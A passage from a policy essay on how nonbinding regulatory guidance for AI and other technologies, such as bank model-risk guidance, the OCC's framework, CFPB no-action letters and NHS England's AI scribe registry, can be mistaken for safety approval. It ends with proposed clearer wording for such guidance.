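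Crash reports are limited in a different way, because they arrive after people have been exposed to the technology and NHTSA's order does not collect the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. A company with 40 crashes in 10 million miles has a tenth the crash rate of one with 40 in a million, but their crash counts are the same. In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano used the company's mileage to compare 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They found that the driverless cars had far fewer crashes with injuries. The mileage came from the company, but outsiders can check the crashes against the reports that NHTSA publishes.

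That is good evidence about Waymo's cars in the places where they had driven, but it does not apply to a rival's cars. It also came after the cars were deployed. By early 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, and no federal official had to approve the driving software first. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to revise three sets of vehicle standards for cars without a steering wheel or pedals. These changes would adapt rules about equipment such as windscreen wipers and gear displays, but would not set a driving test.

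Driverless services grew mostly after 2022, at least five years after the federal guidance, so the guidance is unlikely to have either delayed or triggered their growth. The limiting factor was probably the technology. Binding state permit requirements did not keep the services away either. Two of Waymo's largest markets, San Francisco and Los Angeles, are in California, which requires permits to test and to carry paying passengers, and which suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the 2023 crash. Adoption can therefore be rapid under a permit requirement, but California's example does not show that permits speed adoption, because many of the industry's engineers and customers are also there.

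### Why bank guidance had more force

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It applied to models, meaning methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a formula that predicts which borrowers will default. The agencies wanted banks to keep an inventory of their models and to document, monitor and, above all, validate them.

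Validation meant that people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval checked whether it worked. They examined the theory and data behind it before the bank relied on it. If the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 350 did, the validators would look for the cause and restrict the model's use or send it back for repair. The agencies called this "effective challenge", and it required validators to have enough authority inside the bank to force a change.

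Like NHTSA's guidance, SR 11-7 was not binding, but banks generally treated it as if it were. Examiners visited regularly and could formally require a bank's board to fix weak validation, and poor ratings could delay a merger or expansion. Parrillo found similar pressure wherever a firm depends on one regulator for years.

The 2011 guidance therefore produced something close to safety assurance without a binding rule or government testing of models. A bank's validators could reject a model, and examiners could check that the validators were doing their job. NHTSA's self-assessments had no such validators or examiners. The comparison is limited because bank supervisors mainly wanted to protect banks. Even the 2026 version of the guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so a model that treated customers badly without costing the bank money could have passed.

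### The exclusion of generative AI

On 17 April 2026, the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its effort to reduce "unnecessary burden". The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge by objective experts. It is less prescriptive about how a bank organises the work, and states that the quality of validation depends on rigour rather than structure. It also recommends closer monitoring or limits on use if a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it.

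The agencies stated more explicitly than before that the guidance lacks legal force, writing that a bank would not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a notice from the agency that insures deposits, is worded slightly more carefully and says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A footnote in SR 26-2 explains the difference by noting that examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law.

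Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on a user's behalf. The agencies called these systems "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls through their existing risk management. The guidance still covers other AI, so a bank can consult SR 26-2 about a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not about an AI agent that reads the score, writes to the applicant and releases the money.

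Wu had argued that informal guidance is most useful when technology is changing fast. The bank regulators treated the same speed of change as a reason to say nothing specific. They had a practical excuse, since much of model validation compares predictions with what later happened, and a letter drafted by a chatbot has no single correct outcome to compare it with. But a bank can still count how often the letters contain a false statement, and the principle of an independent check applies to an agent at least as well as to a formula.

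The exclusion did not exempt generative AI from supervision. A national bank that let an unreliable agent make payments could still face action for an unsafe practice. In September, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some tools to make sure these systems operated safely. But the bank no longer had a published description of the checks that would satisfy examiners.

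### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, six and a half months after SR 26-2, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these systems. Following an executive order from that autumn, the OCC calls them "super intelligence". It uses the term for everything previously called artificial intelligence, including chatbots that draft routine emails, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Researchers normally use the term for AI far more capable than people.

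The framework has six pillars. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical agent that refunds disputed card payments.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | It may refund up to $200 but not close accounts |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | Customers lose money, or the bank pays false claims |
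| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | An employee approves unusual refunds |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | A named manager receives error reports |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures and recovers | Staff can switch the agent off and take over |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Independent testers try to trick it |

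The OCC also describes what it calls illustrative risk tiers. It suggests classifying a system by the harm it could do, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds factors such as whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are. Higher-risk uses may warrant less autonomy, more human oversight and more independent validation.

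This approach is more useful than a boundary based on the type of technology, such as the one in SR 26-2. It puts the refund agent under closer scrutiny because the agent moves money, whether or not it uses a language model.

The OCC says the framework creates no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. That position will be hard to maintain in practice. Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider, and a compliance officer who knows the likely questions has good reason to prepare answers. The framework may come to work as SR 11-7 did, although the OCC has written most of it in terms of what a bank "may" do.

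### Bank use of AI without guidance

The seven months between SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework are a weak test of whether banks need guidance before they adopt AI. In November the OCC wrote that banks "continue to deploy" these systems in new uses. It gave no figures, so the statement shows that adoption continued but not whether it sped up or slowed down. Banks had also been adopting generative AI well before April. By early 2025, for example, JPMorgan Chase had made its in-house assistant available to about 200,000 employees.

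Continued growth in AI use is evidence against the strong claim that firms will not adopt AI until a regulator publishes guidance on it. It does not show whether firms would have adopted more with clearer guidance, and neither does the growth of AI use in Europe while the AI Act was unsettled.

Adoption could also grow without guidance for several reasons that have little to do with whether clarity matters. Some banks had probably been applying SR 11-7 to generative AI because it defined a model broadly. When the agencies excluded these systems, a bank could conclude that it no longer had to validate them so thoroughly. Adoption might then have risen because the requirements seemed lighter, even though they had become less clear.

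Banks may also have received private advice. Large banks talk to their examiners throughout the year, and an examiner who raises no objection to a project gives the bank a fairly strong signal. A lack of published guidance is therefore a poor measure of regulatory uncertainty in banking, though it would be a better one for a small software company that has never met its regulator.

Timing is another problem. If a bank takes nine months to turn an approved project into a working system, everything it launched before mid-January 2027 was approved before SR 26-2 appeared. Launches in the summer of 2026 would mostly reflect decisions made under the old guidance. Rapid improvements in the models and competitors' use of them would also have encouraged banks to go ahead regardless of the guidance. Many uses, such as drafting and searching documents, are also easy to abandon, as were the free tools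 that spread through European firms.

The dates on which banks approved each AI project would be better evidence than the launch dates. A researcher could compare approvals of generative tools with approvals of the older kinds of machine learning that stayed within SR 26-2, at the same banks, before and after April. If missing guidance discourages adoption, approvals of generative tools should have fallen below their earlier trend, particularly for agents that are expensive to build into payment or lending systems. The rapid improvement of generative AI would tend to raise approvals, so a fall would be more informative than a rise.

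The OCC's framework allows a second comparison because the OCC issued it alone and it covers only the banks the OCC supervises. Researchers could compare those banks with similar ones supervised by state agencies, which oversee about 79% of US banks. That comparison is already harder because the states' umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for its own examiners in September, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The useful period is therefore the weeks between the two documents, when many state-supervised banks had a published guide to their examiners' questions and national banks did not.

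## Whether buyers and the public read guidance as approval

Compliance staff who read bank guidance know what it is for, but a vendor's customers may see only a brochure's claim that the product follows a regulator's guidance. If they mistake that claim for approval, the harm depends partly on what they think approval establishes, and many people think it establishes more than it does.

### What people think drug approval means

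Two doctors, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, ran a randomised online trial with 2,944 American adults (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011). Of the participants, 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, 2011). A quarter believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are wrong, because the FDA weighs benefits against harms and will approve a drug with serious side effects if the disease is serious enough.

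Approval also leaves a lot unknown. Schwartz and Woloshin point out in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products* that every new drug has a short track record when it reaches the market. Their example is Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis. Its makers withdrew it after two cases of an often fatal brain infection and reintroduced it once the risk factors were known. New cases then appeared in patients who had seemed to be at low risk.

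Participants in the trial had to choose between a cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol. They also chose between a new heartburn drug and one that had been on sale for eight years. A control group got no explanation. A second group read a short account of what doctors did not yet know about such drugs, and a third read the same account plus advice on which kind to ask for.

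| Choice | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

A few sentences of explanation therefore changed the choices of 12 to 19 people in every hundred. The advice made no further difference, so people could apply the information themselves. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes this conclusion. The choices were hypothetical, and a patient with a doctor's recommendation might behave differently.

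The trial was about real approvals, so it does not show that anyone mistakes guidance for approval. But it suggests that the mistake could be worse than in the earlier numerical example, where the buyer knew that a screen lets some unsafe tools through. Someone who thinks regulators approve only products without serious risks would trust the tool even more.

### The disclaimer on supplement labels

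Companies can sell dietary supplements in the US without first showing the FDA that they work. Under a 1994 law, a label that makes certain health claims must carry a notice in bold type: "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration." The notice adds that the product is not meant to treat or prevent any disease. It is a good way to test whether a plain disclaimer stops people from assuming official approval.

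Disclaimers on dietary supplements do little to make consumers aware that the FDA hasn't approved the products. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarises a review of 11 studies in *Health Affairs*, which found that consumers largely ignore the disclaimer and wrongly believe that the government vouches for the products. According to the trade magazine MM&M, people who saw the disclaimer rated a supplement's safety much as the control groups did, and many dismissed it as legal self-protection. The review also found that people thought a product was safer when it had FDA approval, so consumers evidently care whether the FDA has approved something.

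The wording may be partly to blame. The notice says that the FDA has not evaluated "this statement", so a reader could suppose that the FDA has evaluated the pills but not the claim. Other words on the label also weaken the notice. A large survey described in EMJ's *Supplement Labels Overstate Heart Health Benefits* found that people often take phrases such as "heart health" to mean that a supplement prevents disease.

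FDA (2025) told supplement companies in a December letter that it was considering requests to change the rule on where the notice must appear. Moving the notice probably won't matter much if so few people act on it now.

These results differ from those of the drug trial, in which a short text did change people's choices. Participants in that trial had the text in front of them when they chose, and it gave them a reason to prefer one of two products. The supplement notice is the same small print on every competing bottle, and it doesn't help a shopper choose between them.

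### Which firms seek a trust seal

A seal can mislead even if everyone understands what it means, because the firms that want it most may be the ones that least deserve it. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* studied seals that websites display to reassure visitors. The best-known issuer was TRUSTe, which certified sites' privacy practices. The study compared certified and uncertified sites among more than 500,000 popular ones, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

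Economists call this adverse selection. An obscure site that plans to spam its visitors gains much more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust, so it has a stronger reason to apply. If the issuer checks little, both can get the seal. Even a modest effect can make the seal a sign that a site is less trustworthy. Almost 95% of the certified sites were fine, and the figures imply that untrustworthy sites were only a little over twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal.

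TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result, since an issuer can reject 12% of applicants and still attract a worse pool than the web at large. TRUSTe's better objection was that its standards concerned privacy, so a site could handle personal data as promised and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests on other grounds. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

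Checking appears to be the remedy. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had slight positive value.

Exemption guidance works differently, because it covers every product in a class and no vendor has to apply. Even so, vendors without a good clinical trial or other evidence to show may be more likely to open a sales meeting with the guidance. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

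### Upstart's no-action letter

The clearest case of firms using a regulator's informal act as a credential involves the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law. In September 2017 it issued its first no-action letter, a statement that staff do not plan to recommend action against a company over a particular matter. The letter went to Upstart, whose AI model helped banks decide whom to give personal loans and at what price. The model used credit records along with information such as education and job history. Upstart wanted assurance under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending.

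In their letter to Upstart, CFPB (2017) staff wrote that they had "no present intention" to recommend action over the company's model. An appendix stated that the letter was not a legal determination, a legal interpretation or a safe harbor (a shield against liability), and that staff did not necessarily agree with Upstart's analysis. CFPB (2017) also said in its public announcement that the letter did not endorse particular variables or techniques.

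Upstart called the letter "a significant leap forward for the lending industry". Its chief executive, Dave Girouard, told the news site Future Nexus that the letter "validates" that lenders can use AI "within the bounds of fair lending laws", although the appendix had left that question open.

The bureau contributed to the impression by publishing results from the programme, which made Upstart's own numbers look more like a regulator's findings. Upstart still says on its *Advocacy* page that these results "confirmed" a significant increase in access to credit at lower interest rates. Banking Dive attributes the figures, 27% more loans with rates averaging 16% lower, to Upstart's own reporting.

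In November 2020 the bureau gave Upstart a second three-year letter, and Upstart went public the next month. Around the same time, nonprofit groups questioned its use of applicants' education, and Upstart agreed to an independent monitor. The monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. The two sides then reached an impasse over how to assess compliance with the law, according to CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025). Upstart says the audit "reached a successful conclusion". A disparity does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, but the dispute shows that the model's compliance was not settled in 2017.

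#### How the letter ended

In April 2022 Upstart told the bureau that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model. When the bureau asked for more time to review them, Upstart asked to shorten the letter's term so that the letter would expire immediately. The bureau treated this as a request to end the letter. CFPB (2022) noted that Upstart could then change its model without the bureau's review.

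The bureau wrote in the termination order that it had not endorsed the model and had not done the analysis needed to say whether the model broke the law. It saw a risk that the public "could misconstrue" the letter as a finding that the model complied with the law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes a further reason, which is that the bureau felt it would have to monitor the model more rigorously to keep the letter in place responsibly, because people might read the letter as an endorsement, and this would take longer. The letter was meant to give an innovative company more freedom, but it became a source of delay, partly because of how outsiders might read it.

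It is harder to say how many outsiders did misread the letter. The bureau's 2025 policy states that observers "appear to have interpreted" it as an endorsement, and cites a single paper on Upstart's lending. The 2022 version of that paper, *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022), states that the CFPB "found that its review did not warrant" any action against the company. This wording presents a statement of staff's intentions as a finding, but it does not say that the model was lawful. One of the three authors worked for Upstart, so the paper is poor evidence of how a disinterested reader would take the letter. The bureau also had reason to stress the danger of misreading, since it had just called its own no-action programme ineffective.

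Upstart's growth also does not show that the letter won it customers. The bureau noted in its 2025 policy that Upstart became a market leader after the letter, although other companies had similar models, and that its bank partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021. But on the day it announced the letter, Upstart said its monthly lending had already more than tripled since the start of the year.

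### Payactiv's sandbox order

Payactiv lets employees draw earned wages before payday. On 30 December 2020 the CFPB gave it a sandbox approval, which is legally much stronger than a no-action letter. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues an approval order to facilitate employee access* (2020) explains that this kind of approval gives a safe harbor for conduct the bureau finds compliant with named legal provisions. In Payactiv's case, the provisions came from the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose the cost of credit. The bureau ruled on compliance with those provisions without deciding whether the product was good for workers.

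The CFPB's order on Payactiv covered only one law, but it was easy to mistake for a general approval of the company's products. McGuireWoods' *A detailed look at the CFPB's historic approval* (2021) reprints a statement in which Payactiv's chief legal officer said he was proud that the company was "the first and only" provider with this approval. Bloomberg Tax's *PayActiv Gets CFPB Approval for Earned Wage Access Service* (2020) opened by saying that the bureau "gave its blessing" to the products, though its next sentence correctly limited the order to one law. The bureau itself had used the word "approval" in the order's title.

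In October 2021, 96 organisations and individuals urged the bureau to regulate such products as credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022). On 3 June 2022 the bureau told Payactiv that it was considering ending the order because of public statements "wrongly suggesting a CFPB endorsement" (CFPB, 2022). Later that month Payactiv said that it planned to change its fees, which would have required an amended order, and asked the bureau to end the existing one instead. The bureau did so on 30 June. Both companies' formal reason for giving up their special status was to change their products, but only Payactiv had first received a warning about its publicity.

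The bureau later tried to prevent a repetition. Its January 2025 policy barred companies from advertising a sandbox approval, which the bureau considered "inherently deceptive to consumers". The bureau would also invite an applicant's competitors to apply, so that no firm could present itself as the only one approved. Four months later, on 12 May 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025), including the sandbox policy (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*).

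Readers can also apply general guidance more broadly than its terms allow. In 2020 the bureau published an advisory opinion that certain wage advances were not credit, but only if they were completely free. It rescinded the opinion in January 2025. According to NCLC (2025), a consumer group that had opposed the opinion, the bureau found that people had misunderstood and misused it to argue that such advances in general are not credit. Later that year the bureau reversed itself again with a new opinion on earned wage access (EWA), and the headline of Payactiv's *A Win for Workers* (2025) said the opinion "Confirms EWA is Not a Loan". The text below the headline makes a narrower claim, that EWA is not credit under the Truth in Lending Act.

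### NHS England and AI note-taking

Something similar happened in health care, with a document much closer to ordinary practice guidance. In April 2025, NHS England, which runs England's public health service, published guidance on AI note-taking tools. The guidance sets out what hospitals and family doctors should check before using one, but it does not approve any product.

In June NHS England told the health service not to use tools that fell short of its standards. According to a summary by SSLMCs, a group of committees that represents family doctors, a tool that summarises consultations needs at least Class I medical device status from the regulator, the MHRA. An organisation must assess clinical safety and data protection before using the tool, and liability for a non-compliant tool falls on that organisation or on the individual clinician. The warning suggests that some doctors were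 using tools nobody had properly checked. They may have started before the guidance appeared, so the warning does not show that the guidance encouraged them.

Class I is the lowest-risk class of medical device. Makers of most Class I devices declare that their own products meet the requirements and then register with the MHRA. A hospital that hears "registered medical device" may wrongly assume that an outside body has examined the product.

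A month after the warning, the supplier Augnito described its product as "approved by the NHS" in a press release, *NHS-Ready AI Medical Scribe* (2025), although the guidance had not given that approval. In the next paragraph, Augnito made the more modest claim that the product was among the first to align fully with the guidelines.

#### Who checks the registry

NHS England then decided to create a registry of ambient voice technology suppliers. Its chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, called the registry a "tactical response" to how the NHS was using the technology, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers and later grew to 30.

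NHS England's registry for ambient voice technology is "self-certified", and suppliers "self-declare compliance", in words quoted by HTN's *NHS England plans self-certified supplier registry for ambient voice technology solutions*. Suppliers must still submit an application through a portal for review, according to NHS England's official notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025). NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists those that "have provided evidence" of meeting the criteria, but it also states that all assurance and decision-making "sits with your local NHS organisation, not NHS England".

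The hospital therefore has to check the product, but the registry saves it from having to collect the supplier's documents. This especially helps a small practice that would not know what to ask for. A listing does not mean that NHS England has measured how often the tool leaves an allergy out of the notes. If 200 practices each assume that it has, nobody will measure that error rate.

NHS England's publicity makes that assumption more likely. Its announcement of the list, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), said that the tools "accurately" generate transcripts and summaries. A practice manager could reasonably conclude that the health service had tested the 19 products for accuracy. One listed supplier, T-Pro, called the registry self-certified but also wrote that its inclusion "reflects decades of experience", which implies that someone had assessed its record.

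Edelman's selection effect is probably weaker here than it was for web seals. If hospitals expect every supplier to be on the list, good suppliers have to join too, so a listing is weak evidence of either good or bad quality.

### Labels on AI products

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how hospital buyers read an agency's guidance on AI. Slightly older experiments show that people react to labels on AI. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a certification label for AI. The label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, for both low-stakes and high-stakes purposes. That response is reasonable if an independent auditor backs the label but mistaken if the supplier awarded it to itself. The study was not designed to test whether people would notice the difference.

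People also read more into a label than its words mean. For a 2024 article, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines, some labeled "AI-generated", to nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. They reported that the label made people rate headlines as less accurate, even true ones written by humans. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article unsupervised, though the label did not mean that. This misreading counted against AI, so if a label mentions both AI and an official body, the mention of AI could lower readers' trust while the mention of the official body raises it.

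### Specialist readers

Professionals often understand that these documents are not approvals. When the Upstart letter came out, Cocheo's *CFPB grants first no-action letter* warned bankers that it did not give unlimited permission. Future Nexus printed Girouard's claim that the letter validated the industry, but also the bureau's statement that it was not an endorsement. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, an article for suppliers by the law firm Bird & Bird, has a section on what the registry is and is not. The lawyers disagreed about how much the FDA's 2026 exemptions had changed, but they all treated the exemptions as statements about enforcement.

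Specialists also wrongly describe guidance as approval, mostly in their summaries. A law firm's article on Mondaq, *CFPB issues first no-action letter to online lender using alternative data*, says the Upstart letter "green-lights" the use of alternative data. This fairly describes the letter's practical effect on Upstart, but a bank that relied on the description could have been in trouble, because the letter applied only to Upstart.

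Neither the experiments nor the cases directly show how hospital buyers read guidance. The drug and supplement studies tested members of the public, who had no lawyer or procurement department, and used product information instead of agency documents. The CFPB cases involved professional audiences, but the bureau had dealt with each company individually and named it in a published document. That looks much more like an approval than a policy covering a whole class of software does, so ordinary guidance probably misleads fewer people than the CFPB letters could.

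A hospital's lawyer is perhaps the person least likely to confuse an exemption with an approval. But when the hospital asks whether it may buy the triage tool, the lawyer correctly answers yes. The managers and doctors who then decide whether to run a three-month trial may have read only that answer.

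## How to write AI guidance that does not imply a safety approval

An agency can say in the first sentence of its guidance that it has not tested the product, so that a hospital manager who reads no further still learns this. US agencies already have rules for writing guidance, but the officials who drafted those rules worried mostly that firms would mistake advice for law.

### What the US rules require

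Before FDA adopted its regulation on guidance in 2000, one commenter asked for a list of the principles of a good guidance document. FDA declined to provide one, but said in the Federal Register (2000) that a good document, for example, represents the agency's current thinking and makes clear that it creates no enforceable requirements.

Seven years later the White House budget office (OMB) set similar rules for most of the executive branch in its *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007). An agency has to name the office that issued an important document, the people it applies to, its date and the law it interprets. OMB also supplied a model disclaimer telling readers they may take another approach if it satisfies the law. OMB knew that nonbinding statements can change what people do, and pointed out that businesses might react if an agency announced when it considers a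 product unsafe. Yet its disclaimer deals only with legal effect, as does the OCC's statement that its AI framework creates no expectations for banks.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, comes closer to what a buyer needs. In 2017 it recommended that agencies make clear that policy statements are not binding and let people propose alternatives. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2019) extended most of that advice to interpretive rules and added that agencies should explain in each rule how far readers can rely on it. An agency could do this by telling readers that they can rely on a document for the agency's enforcement plans but not for the safety of any product. However, the Conference was thinking of legal interpretations, and agencies are free to ignore its advice.

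None of these texts requires an agency to state whether it has examined a product. They also don't cover much of what buyers read. FDA excludes press materials, speeches and general information for health professionals from its definition of guidance, so these need not carry the notice about legal effect. A doctor who learns about an exemption through a press release may never see that notice.

The passages on legal effect in FDA's regulation were worded the same in August 2026 as in 2019. Elsewhere in government, agencies have been under pressure to relax rules faster. According to the National Law Review, a later OMB memo cut White House review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, or in some cases 14. In the memo, OMB also urged agencies to repeal rules without first inviting comment if they consider those rules unlawful.

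### A paragraph that follows the rules

Suppose the regulator in the hospital example had announced its exemption like this.

> This guidance represents the agency's current thinking and is not binding. The agency considers AI triage software for emergency departments to be low risk. To give patients faster access to safe and effective tools, it does not currently intend to enforce premarket review requirements for software that meets the criteria in this document. Developers should follow good testing and monitoring practices.

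This invented paragraph would meet most of the FDA and OMB requirements if it included a date, an office and a legal citation. A hurried manager could still conclude from it that triage tools are low risk, safe and effective, and that any product on sale has met official criteria. Here is a rewrite.

> The agency has not tested or approved any product covered by this guidance, and the guidance is not legally binding. Hospitals should check a product's safety before they use it on patients. The law requires the agency to review AI triage software before sale. The agency does not currently intend to enforce this requirement if a nurse assesses every patient and sets the final order, and if the maker gives buyers the test results described below, tells the agency each year how many patients the software has ranked, and does not claim or imply that the agency has approved the software. The agency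 expects nurses to catch many of the software's mistakes, but it has not measured how often any product ranks a seriously ill patient too low. Buyers should ask who tested the product, which version and which patients the tests covered, and how many seriously ill patients the product ranked too low. Makers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, as the device reporting regulation requires. The agency will review this policy by 31 March 2029, or sooner if it receives more than 15 reports of serious harm in a year. It plans to give a year's notice before it enforces the review requirement, unless patients are in danger.

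### The opening sentence

The rewrite opens with what the agency did not do, because a manager deciding whether to run a trial needs to know that more than the document's legal status. It also drops "safe and effective", which described tools that nobody had examined. An agency that has tested a few products should name them and state what it tested.

Evidence is mixed on whether such a sentence works. Shoppers largely ignore the disclaimer on dietary supplements, but a short explanation that helped people compare drugs changed their choices. A statement that the agency has tested nothing applies equally to every triage tool, so hospitals may ignore it. The rewrite therefore follows it immediately with an instruction for the hospital to do its own checks, and later gives the questions to ask.

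The sentence takes almost no effort to add. The main risk is that some readers will take "not approved" to mean illegal or dangerous. A hospital that avoids a good tool for that reason loses the legal clarity the guidance was meant to provide.

### Three different legal positions

Words such as "exempt", "permitted" and "compliant" can describe different situations. A product may fall outside the law, an agency may have chosen not to enforce it, or the agency may have reviewed the product and allowed its sale. The agency should use a different sentence for each situation.

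| Legal position | Plain wording | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not regulated | "The law does not require us to review this product." | Nothing about safety; only a change in the law or in how the agency reads it would bring a review |
| Not enforced | "The law requires a review, but we do not currently intend to enforce it." | The agency has not reviewed the product and could demand a review later |
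| Reviewed | "We reviewed the evidence for this product and allowed its sale for this use." | Someone examined this product, but perhaps not for the buyer's patients or the latest version |

The last row avoids "found safe" because many people already think approval means a product has no serious risks. Naming the use reminds a children's hospital that the agency may have seen evidence only from adults.

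Nobody seems to have tested whether buyers understand these distinctions better than the usual wording. The CFPB's experience offers some support for making them, since companies and journalists turned its narrow statements about enforcement or a single law into general praise. The drawback is mostly political, because an agency that writes "not enforced" has to admit that it is not carrying out a review the law requires.

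The rewrite also replaces "low risk" with the agency's reason for considering the risk low, which a buyer can check. If a hospital plans to let the software sort the queue overnight with no nurse present, the manager can see that the agency's reasoning no longer applies.

### What buyers should ask for

When an agency stops reviewing products, someone else has to provide the safety assurance, and specific questions make that easier for buyers. "Is it accurate?" is a poor question. If 100 of 10,000 emergency patients are seriously ill, a tool that ranks all 100 too low and everyone else correctly is 99% accurate. For buyers, the rewrite therefore includes the question "How many seriously ill patients did the tool rank too low?"

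The US government has begun to ask similar questions as a buyer. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, an OMB memo directs agencies to get documents from AI vendors, including test scores for accuracy and bias, and requires vendors to give users a way to send feedback. This shows that a large customer can demand evidence without a law requiring review. A clinic with one manager has less bargaining power, so it gains more from an official list of questions that every vendor expects to see.

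A vendor may have chosen a test that favors its product, so a hospital should still run its own silent trial before using the product for something as serious as triage. The main burden falls on vendors that have no good results to show. Small hospitals may also struggle to judge the results, though several could share one trial if their patients are similar.

### Claims of endorsement

Even when guidance is carefully worded, a vendor can present it as an approval in its marketing. Payactiv and Upstart both received documents with explicit limits, but neither company's publicity conveyed those limits well. The rewrite therefore makes the exemption conditional on the vendor not claiming approval.

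A condition of this kind has some force even in a nonbinding document. Breaking it is not in itself an offence, but a maker that does so loses the agency's promise of restraint, and the agency can then enforce the review requirement already in law. This works only where the law requires review. Congress removed much administrative software from device law, so FDA has no review requirement to enforce for those products. If an agency applies its conditions too rigidly, a court could also treat them as a rule made without the required procedure.

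Someone has to check that makers comply. Agency staff could search product pages and sales material a few times a year and publish the warnings they send. Makers would also benefit from one sentence they may safely use, because a ban with no permitted wording invites disputes over individual words. An example is "The agency has not reviewed this product and does not currently require a review."

There is hardly any evidence on how well it works to ban companies from advertising an agency's approval. The CFPB barred companies from advertising its sandbox approvals in January 2025 but withdrew the policy four months later. An agency also has to watch its own publicity. NHS England called its supplier list self-certified, yet its press release described the tools as accurate. OMB already asks agency staff to describe a document's legal effect properly when they speak to the public, and staff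 could take the same care in describing what the agency has tested.

### Review dates and reopening

FDA took until 2005 to withdraw a draft software policy it had last revised in 1989. Its regulation commits it to review guidance "periodically" but sets no deadline. A fixed review date would let readers see when a review is overdue. The Administrative Conference advises agencies to mark each document as current or withdrawn and link to its replacement, so a hospital that finds an old copy on a vendor's website could check whether it still applies.

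Some agencies go further and set a policy to expire. The OMB memo on buying AI lapses after two years unless the director extends it, according to GovCIO Media. Automatic expiry forces a decision, but it brings back the legal doubt that guidance was supposed to remove. Suppose a triage tool costs a hospital 100 and is worth 36 a year for five years. If the policy exempting the tool expired after two years, the hospital would get 72 of value and lose 28. If the agency instead reviewed the policy after two years and gave a year's notice before ending it, the hospital would get at least 108 and gain at least 8.

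That is why the rewrite has a review date and a notice period but no expiry date. An agency can't fully bind itself to the notice period through guidance, but it can state its intention to follow it. The Conference recommends that, before changing an interpretation, agencies consider the interests of people who reasonably relied on it. The exception for danger is necessary because a hospital's investment is a poor reason to leave patients exposed to a known fault.

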